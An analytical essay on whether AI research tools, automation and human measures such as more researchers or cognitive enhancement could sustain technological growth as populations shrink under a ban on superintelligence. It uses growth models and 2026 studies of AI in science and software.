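History gives a rough idea of how many people an industrial economy needs. In 1960, North America, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan together had fewer than a billion people, and they made transistors, antibiotics, jet airliners and nuclear power stations. The Soviet Union and its Eastern European allies had about 300 million people and built most of these things despite limited trade with the West, though they copied many Western designs and bought some Western machinery. Today's most advanced chips probably require more people, because they depend on suppliers in several rich countries with a combined population of over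 600 million, and on customers around the world.

Counting specialists gives a similar answer. The last edition of the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* listed nearly 13,000 occupations. If each needs at least 1,000 people to train successors and cover for one another, the economy needs at least 13 million workers, or about 26 million people if half the population works. But many listed occupations include several distinct skills. If there are ten times as many specialties as listed occupations, the minimum is 260 million people. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and some specialties survive with far fewer practitioners.

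These estimates suggest that a billion people could keep most of today's technology, with less variety and slower replacement of equipment. At 100 million, it is seriously doubtful that people could still make advanced chips and drugs for rare diseases, and 10 million would probably have to return to much simpler industry. Growth would have faded long before the population shrank this far, since most of the slowdown in Jones's newer model comes within the first century. A civilization would therefore spend centuries with nearly constant technology before it had too few people to maintain it. If fertility fell to East Asian levels, this would take half as long.

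### What AI tools could preserve

A tool-only civilization could use AI to reduce the loss of skills. Language models can turn old manuals, code and interviews with retiring engineers into searchable instructions, which would have helped with Fogbank. AI tutors could teach rare trades that no longer have enough students to fill a class. In Henrich's model, better teaching lowers *a*, the amount by which a typical copy falls short, and so reduces the number of learners needed to maintain a skill. A skill with *a* = 9*b* needs about 4,600 learners, but if tutoring reduces *a* to 7*b*, it needs about 600.

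If everyone learns from the same tutor, though, their copies may vary less, which would lower *b* as well. If *b* also falls by a quarter in this example, the threshold rises to about 6,300, higher than before the tutors arrived. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) reports a related result, that a population can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from a few. Tutors would help most if they taught the standard method reliably and left students free to experiment.

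Automated upkeep, such as software that repairs old code or robots that inspect bridges, would let fewer workers maintain the same infrastructure. AI could also lower fixed costs that consist mainly of skilled labor, such as engineering design. But it would not add customers for a chip plant or patients for a clinical trial. AI tools also run on chips that wear out, and chip making is one of the industries most dependent on a large market. If the population became too small to support advanced chip plants, people would have to run their AI tools on older chips, which simpler plants can make, or do the work without AI and with fewer specialists than before.

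## How much extra research capacity would offset the decline

AI tools that preserve old skills do not by themselves produce new ideas. For technology to keep improving as the number of researchers falls, each remaining researcher has to accomplish more, and the idea equation gives the amount.

Effective research input is all the research that people and machines do, counted in units of human researchers. The formula that gives β also implies that this input has to grow at β*g*/λ for technology to grow at a steady rate *g*. With β = 3 and λ = 1, technology growth of 1 percent a year takes 3 percent more research every year. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, each one's output has to rise by about 4 percent a year. Jones's second set of values, β = 2 and λ = 0.75, reduces this only to about 3.7 percent.

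Only one of the four percentage points of required annual growth in output per researcher comes from the shrinking population. A constant population would still need the other three, because ideas get harder to find. After 250 years, when the population has fallen to about a twelfth of its starting size, each researcher would have to accomplish as much as 22,000 do today. The past growth of American research effort is not a precedent, because it came mostly from hiring more researchers, which a shrinking society cannot keep doing.

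A society could also accept slower growth. The table covers the case in which the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, with β = 3 and λ = 1.

| Yearly rise in output per researcher | Rise after a century | Effective research input | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Falls 1% a year | Income levels off at 1.59 times today's |
| 0.5% | 1.6-fold | Falls 0.5% a year | Income levels off at 1.91 times today's |
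| 1% | 2.7-fold | Constant | Income rises without limit, but ever more slowly |
| 2% | 7.4-fold | Grows 1% a year | Growth settles at 0.33% a year |
| 4% | 55-fold | Grows 3% a year | Growth stays at 1% a year |

Income has a ceiling only if output per researcher grows more slowly than the population shrinks. To avoid a ceiling, output per researcher must grow about 0.5 percent a year if fertility stays at 1.8 children per woman, and about 2 percent a year if it stays at one.

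### Why one-off gains fall short

A new tool that doubled every researcher's output but never improved further would raise the income ceiling from 1.59 to 1.91 times today's level, just as a doubling through urbanization would. A tenfold gain would raise it to 3.14 times, and a hundredfold gain to 6.7 times. The ceiling rises much less than research output does because ideas get harder to find.

A tenfold gain in research capacity would at first raise growth from 1 to 10 percent a year. Income would double within about 25 years, but by then growth would have dropped back to 1 percent, and it would keep falling. After 230 years the population would be a tenth of its original size, so total research would be back at today's level, and the remaining ideas would be much harder to find.

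A one-off hundredfold gain in research capacity would keep total research above today's level for 460 years. That could be enough if birth rates recovered in the meantime.

### Research as a set of tasks

To see whether machines could keep adding research capacity, economists break research down into tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny. Machines already do many research tasks, such as sequencing genomes, solving equations and ordering supplies. In the paper's model, a person or a machine performs each task, and a discovery requires all of them.

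How much the machines help depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If ε is above 1, abundant machine work can replace scarce human work, and accumulating machines is enough to make growth explode. If ε is below 1, every task is essential, and the slowest ones, which economists call weak links, hold back the rest. Aghion and his co-authors consider an ε below 1 the natural case, since research would otherwise already have no need for people. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

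Suppose that people keep a share *h* of the research tasks they do now, and machines do the rest in unlimited amounts. Output per researcher then rises by this factor:

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − ε))

If people keep a twentieth of their tasks, they can put 20 times as much effort into each one. The total gain is about 72-fold at ε = 0.3, because the other tasks no longer hold them back. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses that value of ε for the American economy, and the table applies it to research. The table assumes that the change happens at once and that the population shrinks by 1 percent a year.

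| Share of today's human research tasks that people keep | Output per researcher | Years until total research falls back to today's level | Income ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Unchanged | 0 | 1.6 times today's |
| 50% | 2.7 times today's | 99 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 27 | 330 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 72 | 430 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 720 | 660 | 12.9 |

These are best cases, because machines cost money and some experiments take years no matter how quickly anyone plans them. Even so, the table shows how much Aguirre's condition that people keep the key decisions might limit research. If those decisions made up 1 percent of research, a tool-only civilization could do more research than today for centuries, but if they made up half, tools would delay the slowdown by about a century.

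Output per researcher keeps growing only if people keep handing tasks to machines. In the model, it grows steadily if machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. At ε = 0.3, automating 0.7 percent of those tasks a year offsets a population decline of 1 percent, and automating 2.8 percent a year keeps technology growing at 1 percent.

Automation has reached such rates outside research. Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that people did about two thirds of the tasks in American business in 1950 and a fifth in 2023, so the human share fell by about 1.7 percent a year. At that pace in research, output per researcher would rise by about 2.4 percent a year, and technology would grow by roughly half a percent a year while the population shrank. At the 4.2 percent a year they found in the computer industry, technology would grow by more than 1.5 percent a year.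 But 250 years of automation at the slower rate would leave people with 1.4 percent of the tasks they do now. A society that reserved more than that for people would have to stop automating earlier, and would then get only a one-time gain.

### What a fixed share of automation can achieve

At ε = 1, machines can partly make up for missing people without taking over new tasks. Aghion and colleagues used this case to ask whether growth could explode before machines did every task. They assumed a constant population, but the same derivation works for a population that shrinks at rate η. Let machines do a share *a* of research tasks and a share κ of goods-production tasks, let λ = 1, and let technology grow at rate *g*.

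1. Better technology raises output, some of which pays for more machines, which raise output again. Capital per person therefore grows at *g*/(1 − κ).
2. Since there are fewer people each year, the total stock of machines grows at *g*/(1 − κ) − η.
3. Research input grows at *a* times that rate, minus (1 − *a*) times η for the falling number of researchers. This simplifies to *ag*/(1 − κ) − η.
4. To keep technology growing at *g*, research input has to grow at β*g*.

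Growth therefore survives only if

*g* × (*a*/(1 − κ) − β) ≥ η

Because η is positive, *a*/(1 − κ) must exceed β. Growth must also be fast enough at the start to more than offset the loss of people.

Typical values fall far short of the condition. Capital's share of income, which serves as κ in this model, is usually about a third, and Jones and Tonetti put it at 0.42 for American business in 2023. With κ at 0.42, the left side is 0.86 if machines do half of all research tasks and 1.72 if they do all of them. Both are well below β, which is about 3. Aghion and colleagues' example of a growth explosion, in which machines do half the tasks in both research and production, relies on a β of only 0.5.

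In this model, automating all research is not enough if production stays as it is. Research needs equipment as well as ideas, and a shrinking economy that still relies on human labor cannot add equipment fast enough. If β is 3 and machines do all the research, they also have to do more than two thirds of the work in producing goods for growth to continue. If they do three quarters of it, *a*/(1 − κ) is 4, and growth continues despite a 1 percent population decline only if technology is already growing by at least 1 percent a year.

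Automation therefore has to keep spreading, well beyond laboratories. Jones and Tonetti calculate that American business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. They dated the automation of each task by asking ChatGPT, and their draft warns that the numbers may change. If ε is 0.1, the loss is at least 57 percent. If the true rate of automation was only half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The exact share is therefore doubtful, but even much better looms and tractors seem unlikely to have sustained growth on their own.

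### If computing keeps getting cheaper

The calculation with fixed shares leaves out the fact that a dollar buys better machines every year. If research machines improve by *q* percent a year for the same money, research input grows by an extra *a* × *q*. Income then has no ceiling as long as *a* × *q* exceeds the rate of population decline, which is a much easier condition to meet. If machines do 30 percent of research tasks and κ is a third, improving the machines by about 12 percent a year keeps technology growing at 1 percent while the population shrinks by 1 percent. Chip density grew almost three times that fast for four decades.

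AI has improved faster still. The 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. However, its forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on AI that can replace human researchers. It also forecasts a smaller speedup in fields such as drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. Aguirre's proposed caps would stop the growth of the largest training runs, although tools could still become cheaper to run.

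One weakness of cheap computing for a society with a shrinking population is that ε is probably below 1, which would mean that better machines lose their effect if they keep doing the same tasks. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not speed up.

People also have to invent the better chips. If the number of chip researchers fell by 1 percent a year, chips could improve about 33,000-fold before leveling off, according to Jones's formula for the ceiling with the chip industry's β of 0.2. If machines did 30 percent of research tasks, this improvement would multiply research output by at most 23, raising the income ceiling to about four times today's level. The estimate is rough, and the physical limits of transistors may stop progress much earlier. Chip firms could recruit researchers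 from other fields, but only until they ran out of people to recruit.

### When machines both improve and spread

The second half of Jones and Tonetti's study combines the two forces. Machines improve as ideas accumulate, and they take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people. This automation in turn brings more ideas. The result depends on Φ (phi), the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent.

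Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of automation in American business as a whole, and at 2.06 if the entire economy starts to behave like the computer industry. In the first case, growth rises only from 2.0 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, income in their model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

These simulations assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year instead, growth eventually fades out when Φ is below 1. When Φ is 2.06, growth survives as long as income per person is rising by more than about 1.9 percent a year, and in the simulation that rate starts at 4.2 percent. Whether automation can offset population decline may therefore depend on whether research comes to resemble the computer industry or the rest of the economy. The estimate of Φ for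 the rest of the economy, 0.95, is too close to 1 to be sure that the true value is below 1.

Jones and Tonetti also consider a future in which people always have to perform some tasks, such as looking after a confused patient at night or negotiating a delicate deal. Growth speeds up for decades, then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5 percent a year. A tool-only civilization would reserve more tasks for people by law. If the number of people fell faster than their skill improved, total research would shrink again and income would level off, though perhaps at a very high level.

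Other economists are more optimistic about weak links. Davidson and colleagues (2026) have a model in which growth can explode despite them if automation advances quickly enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps' forecasts to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Part of the disagreement is about why ideas get harder to find. If the main reason is the burden of knowledge, AI could help a lot, since it may be able to learn far more than a person can. But if researchers have made the easy discoveries first, AI would not change what is left to discover, as Aghion and colleagues note.

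### Models in which automation can go too far

The models discussed so far all assume that more automation never reduces progress. In several recent models it can, and the benefits of AI peak before machines do everything.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that invent by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields succeeds less often but leads to more radical inventions. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at low levels of automation firms become more ambitious. But AI helps their competitors too, and a firm that expects a rival to soon replace its product has less reason to attempt a difficult invention. Past a certain level of automation, firms can turn to smaller improvements. Growth may keep rising because small inventions arrive more often, but in some simulations it slows.

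This result assumes that firms innovate for temporary monopoly profits. In the model, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would often choose bolder research than the firms do, so public funding could correct part of the problem. Automation can make firms less ambitious only if bold inventions open up more opportunities for rivals than modest ones do.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) is about how novices become experts. Automation raises output without harming training as long as machines take over only routine tasks that teach little. Once they take over the tasks novices learn from, fewer people acquire expertise, and long-run growth can slow. Growth may still rise if automation also frees enough of the time experts spend on supervision. The loss of expertise matters more for a tool-only civilization, which will always need experts to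 direct its tools and check the results, than for one that automates everything. A graduate student who never has to find the error in an experiment may not learn to recognize one that the software missed.

A similar problem could arise outside laboratories. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which more accurate AI at first helps people make better decisions, but eventually leads them to put so little effort into learning that society's general knowledge erodes. Beyond some level of accuracy, the loss outweighs the gain. That level depends on how strongly people cut back their effort, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis to be tested.

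None of these models establishes where the peak would be in practice, or that there is one. Still, they make it risky to assume that a society can always offset a smaller workforce by handing more tasks to machines. A tool-only civilization might have to keep some jobs that train people, even if its machines could do the work more cheaply.

### Getting more research from people

Extra capacity could also come from people rather than machines, if a larger share of them worked in research. By UNESCO's count, the world had about 1,400 full-time researchers per million people in 2018, while South Korea had about 8,000. If the whole world matched South Korea, it would have nearly six times as many researchers. That would offset about 175 years of population decline at 1 percent a year, but only once. The extra researchers would probably also be less productive on average than the current ones,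 and they would have to leave other jobs in an economy already short of workers.

Some people who could do excellent research never get the chance. Alex Bell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. According to For Our Posterity, Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, including Jones, attributed 20 to 40 percent of American growth over about 50 years to a better match between people's talents and their jobs as barriers fell. Like Jones's "new Einsteins" in China and India, these missing inventors would be a one-off gain. The gain partly overlaps with that from recruiting more researchers, since many of the recruits would be the same people. Yet it may be the most valuable human source of extra research capacity, because it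 adds exceptionally able people and would be desirable even if the population were growing.

Adding 15 years to a 35-year research career would eventually raise the number of active researchers by 43 percent, but only once. If better medicine instead kept lengthening careers by three months every year, roughly as fast as life expectancy rose in the longest-lived countries for much of the past two centuries, the number of researchers per birth would grow by 0.7 percent a year at first. That rate would fall to 0.4 percent after a century, because three months is a smaller proportion of a longer career. Even if careers lengthened at this pace forever, the income ceiling would rise only from 1.59 to about 1.83 times today's level. To achieve these gains, older scientists would also have to stay inventive and make room for new ideas.

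Cognitive enhancement is the most ambitious option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt to developing superintelligence and favor making humans smarter as an alternative. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that parents who chose the most promising of ten embryos could raise their child's expected IQ by about 11.5 points, given much better genetic predictors than scientists had then. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors available in 2019.

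A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the number of people with very high scores. If everyone's IQ rose by 2.5 points, about 1.7 times as many people would score above 145, and if it rose by 11.5 points, more than nine times as many would. Nobody knows how closely scientific progress tracks the number of such people. The larger gain would also require nearly all parents to use in vitro fertilization and to have ten embryos to choose from.

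A single round of selection gives a one-time gain. The gains could continue if each generation selected again and scientists kept finding genetic differences to select for. To offset a population decline of 1 percent a year, each 30-year generation of researchers would have to be about 35 percent more productive than the last. To keep technology growing at 1 percent a year, each would have to be more than three times as productive as the last. A few generations might achieve this, but Shulman and Bostrom expected diminishing returns from repeated selection. The first selected children would take about 40 years to reach the middle of their careers, by which time the number of researchers would have fallen by a third.

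Drugs, gene therapy or brain implants that made adults much smarter would avoid that delay, but none exists yet. Yudkowsky and Soares also favor enhancement because they doubt that today's researchers can make superintelligence safe and hope that smarter people could. In that case, a one-off gain might be enough under a conditional ban, if it came before the research workforce had shrunk too far.

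## What AI tools have added to research so far

To keep technology growing at 1 percent a year while the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, each researcher would have to accomplish about 4 percent more every year. Scientists have used AI tools long enough for economists to measure some of the effects. Most studies count papers, citations or lines of code. The gains are much smaller in the few studies that measure something closer to a finished product.

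### Predicted protein structures

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists need the shape to understand what a protein does and how a drug might bind to it. Finding one by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Laboratories had solved about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s. DeepMind and its partners put more than 200 million predicted structures online for free. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, classes AlphaFold 2 as narrow AI, so it is a good example of the tools that a civilization that forgoes superintelligence would keep.

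Predicted protein structures have made part of the experimental work easier but have not replaced experiments. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories kept solving structures at almost the same rate as before. Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and work out the protein's shape from the resulting pattern, which is quicker if they can start from a similar structure. Before 2021, they used this shortcut for just under half of the crystal structures with no known relative. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because a predicted structure could serve as the starting point.

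Hill and Stein also looked for effects on other biology. Only 8 percent of the roughly 550,000 proteins they studied had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2, so its predictions added much more new information about the other 92 percent. Research on those proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on proteins with known structures, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Some of that work may have come at the expense of proteins with known structures. Even if none did, the total gain was modest, because proteins with known structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers each. By a rough calculation from these figures, protein research as a whole grew by at most 6 to 14 percent.

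The gain had not reached drug development by 2024. Hill and Stein counted early laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs bind to a protein and found no shift toward proteins with newly predicted structures, although the estimate is imprecise. They suspect that structure was only one of several things researchers lacked. Before a company will look for a drug that acts on a protein, biologists have to establish what the protein does and how it contributes to a disease, which takes years of work on cells and animals.

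Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) report in *AI in Science* that researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures than other structural biologists, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Patents were 23 to 34 percent more likely to cite their work. Google DeepMind supported the study, and the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and the report.

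Hill and Stein found that the total number of structures solved barely changed. It should have risen noticeably if AlphaFold 2 had caused its many users to solve nearly 50% more structures. The most likely explanation for the users' higher output is that productive laboratories adopted the tool first. Hill and Stein cite a separate study that found this pattern among structural biologists, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

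### Scientists who use AI publish more

The same problem affects the largest study of AI in science, which covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognize, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI methods. The model identified about 311,000, or 0.75 percent of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

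Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. A tripling is hard to reconcile with the 2.5 percent gain among AlphaFold 2 users, so much of the gap probably reflects which scientists adopt new methods. Most of the AI in their data is older than today's language models. Their preliminary results for the years since 2023 look similar.

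They also measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together, and comparing how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread. The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range. This figure compares AI papers with other papers from the same period, so it does not mean that science covers 4.63 percent fewer topics than it did before AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were crowding around popular results without building on each other's work.

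Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the fact that AI methods work best where data are already plentiful. That would make AI a poor remedy for stagnation if the remaining easy discoveries lie in new fields, where data are scarce. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, drew biologists toward neglected proteins, probably because it supplied information where there had been none. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also found that papers using AI were more novel and more cited, but the size of the benefit depended on how researchers used it, and novelty was high where they adapted AI to the problems of their own field.

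Researchers who study the effects of language models also have trouble knowing who uses them. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) estimated from 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) that researchers who began writing with language models raised their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. They dated each scientist's adoption to the first month in which an abstract looked machine-written. Critics replied that scientists are more likely to have such a month when they are submitting a lot anyway, and that the method finds an effect even with made-up adoption dates.

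A literature review by Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, concludes that AI has clearly raised the number of papers and their share of citations, but that the evidence on novelty and breakthroughs is ambiguous or negative.

### The 2026 surge in preprints

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, avoided having to identify AI users by counting every submission to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Submissions outside computer science grew by about 8 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, close to their historical rate, even though chat assistants such as ChatGPT were spreading quickly. From December 2025 to September 2026, these submissions were 17 percent above that trend. The change came two to four months after companies released models that can carry out long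 tasks with little supervision.

Mathematics changed most. Submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and about two thirds of the growth came from having more authors. Single-author papers increased by 70 percent. Annual growth rose from 4 to 22 percent in theoretical particle physics but slowed from 14 to 11 percent in experimental particle physics. The increase was therefore largest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk.

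This is good evidence that the new systems changed how much researchers write, but weak evidence of how much they discover. Nobody can tell from Contaldi's counts which papers used AI, or which are correct or useful. The server's staff complained of thin, fragmented and machine-written papers, and since 1 October 2026 they have limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Contaldi's own paper illustrates how quickly papers can now be produced. Under his direction, an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work that he estimates would otherwise have taken at least a week.

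### From code to released software

Software is the best field for comparing activity with results because developers record every stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

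The researchers distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete assigned tasks on their own. The table shows output after a developer adopted all three, relative to output without them.

| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
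| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues argue that the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25 at each stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. On that estimate, even unlimited code would increase the number of releases by only a finite amount.

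The gains shrank again when the software reached users. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software and found that more new apps had appeared overall since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps were worse, or people take time to find and adopt new software. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the results might be better. Software is also the most advanced application of generative AI, so gains in other fields may be smaller.

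### Results from general systems in 2026

The most striking results come from general systems that work on one problem for days. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two in mathematics. The first concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that about 42 percent of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its Claude model had raised this to more than 66 percent. A staff member with no mathematical training had set the model to work and let it choose the approach. A second team later reached the same figure by a different method.

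In September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The claimed result is that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to a point where the equations break down. Mathematicians had not finished checking the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model with its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a program that checks every logical step, but OpenAI warned that the others may contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim mathematicians care about.

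Gusev and Bernal Neira, engineers at Purdue University, ran a more modest test with commercially available models. They gave groups of agents a topic, a collection of papers and an instruction to make progress, but no ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. The engineers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that checking everything would take them months. They think much of the output resembles the small advances that make up most of a scientist's work.

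Other attempts have gone worse. Researchers used a partly autonomous system to screen 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 they graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the papers' original authors to judge what the agents wrote. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did a good deal of competent engineering, but the original authors "unambiguously" rejected both of the agents' papers, according to the team's account in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

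Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already settled on their own answers to the same questions. The models have also improved since. Gusev and Bernal Neira compare scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, completes 10 percent of the tasks, while OpenAI reports 65 percent for its newer GPT-6 Astra. A research system that Google built around Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Kirgis's agents, and human reviewers judged its papers to be on a par with accepted conference papers. However, the problems it was given came with programs that scored each attempt, and the evaluation was Google's own. So far agents have done best where a computer can check the answer, as with proofs, code and benchmark scores, which is not possible in much of science.

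### Would a tool-only rule ban the best tools?

Forgoing superintelligence does not by itself rule out systems like these. The Statement on Superintelligence targets only AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and a system that excels at mathematics could fall well short of that. Aguirre's stricter proposal would prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Ten thousand agents that work on a famous problem for 88 hours without human direction come close to that combination. The proposal would clearly allow AlphaFold 2 and chat assistants that answer questions without acting.

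In three years, chat assistants had no visible effect on the number of preprints outside computer science, while the arrival of more autonomous systems coincided with a sharp rise within months. If the number of papers tracked progress, banning autonomous systems while allowing chat assistants would give up most of the benefit.

Defenders of a tool-only rule can reply that human-directed tools provide most of the gain that matters. The software study supports them. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10 percent and interactive agents by about 20 percent, which together account for the whole 30 percent increase. Autonomous agents raised commits further but seem to have added little to finished software. In mathematics, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked with AI agents for about a year to extend a program begun by two other mathematicians. They proved a similar breakdown for two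 related systems of fluid equations, checked the proofs in Lean, and posted them the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's swarm obtained a more famous version of the result, though the two sides dispute whether news of the pair's progress prompted OpenAI's run.

However, Buckmaster and Alpöge relied on general agents, and the same model can work under close direction or alone, depending on its instructions. A ban on such models would have kept Buckmaster and Alpöge from using them. To keep the benefit that defenders claim, a tool-only rule would have to allow powerful general models and restrict how people use them.

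The opposing argument is that human direction becomes the bottleneck as the tools improve. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months building systems in which a person supplied ideas and approved each step, but these produced no substantial body of results. When they stopped intervening, they had results within a day. They judged that their involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait. In a shrinking population, fewer people would be available each year to direct the agents.

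Even when AI produces results on its own, people still have to decide which ones to trust. In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Unchecked papers don't improve technology until someone is willing to build on them. So a ban on autonomous research probably slows progress much less now than one would expect from the counts of papers and code, because human review would limit progress with or without the ban.

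That would change if machines could review research as reliably as experts do. The bar is fairly low, since human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. AI reviewers have so far given mixed results. One study found that nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If AI reviewers overcame these weaknesses, a society that insisted on human approval would give up a great deal of research progress, first in mathematics and computing and later wherever robots could run the experiments.

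### How the gains compare with 4 percent a year

A one-time gain meets the requirement only temporarily. The table shows how long each measured gain would meet it if the gain applied to all research and were caused entirely by AI. The last column uses the lower rate of 1 percent a year, which would only avoid a ceiling on income.

| Gain | Size | Years of growth at 4 percent a year | Years of growth at 1 percent a year |
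|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by AlphaFold 2 users | 2.5% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| All protein research, upper estimate | 6 to 14% | 1.5 to 3 | 6 to 13 |
| Preprints outside computer science | 17% | 4 | 16 |
| Software releases | 30% | 7 | 26 |
| Software commits | 180% | 26 | 103 |
| Papers by scientists who use AI | about 200% | 28 | 111 |

The last two figures measure activity, and the last one depends heavily on who adopts AI. By the other measures, AI tools have so far added between several months and seven years of growth, while a shrinking civilization would need centuries of it.

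The pace of the gains is more encouraging than their size. Developers gained 30 percent in releases over about four years, or more than 6 percent a year, which is faster than the required rate. But each new generation of tools would have to bring a similar gain, and the estimated elasticity of 0.25 makes that increasingly difficult. By the task formula for output per researcher, a century of 4 percent growth would require machines to take over 95 percent of the tasks that researchers do now. After 250 years at that rate, people could keep only about one task in 1,800. Aguirre's condition that people make the key decisions might still be met after a century, but it is hard to see how it could be met after 250 years.

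None of these studies measures growth in technology per researcher, which is the quantity in the requirement. A paper or an app may add nothing to that growth, and a theorem may take decades to affect any product. Large gains on particular tasks can also add up to little overall. Castellacci and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over a decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. This forecast is for the whole economy, and it could prove far too low if AI greatly speeds up research.

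The measurements also come from a period when the number of researchers was growing and companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on general AI. That spending is largely why scientists' tools improved quickly. A tool-only civilization would stop some of it, and its shrinking market would support less of the rest, so the gains since 2022 probably overstate what tools would add each year under a ban.

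## Whether stagnation raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

If AI tools and birth rates were both too weak to sustain progress under a permanent ban, technology would level off when people can already build nuclear weapons and are learning to engineer pathogens. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that stopping there would prolong the danger, because the inventions that might have reduced it would never be made. Aschenbrenner adds in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that people may be advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet advanced enough to care sufficiently about safety. If growth stopped now, he writes, "we would simply stagnate at this high level of risk."

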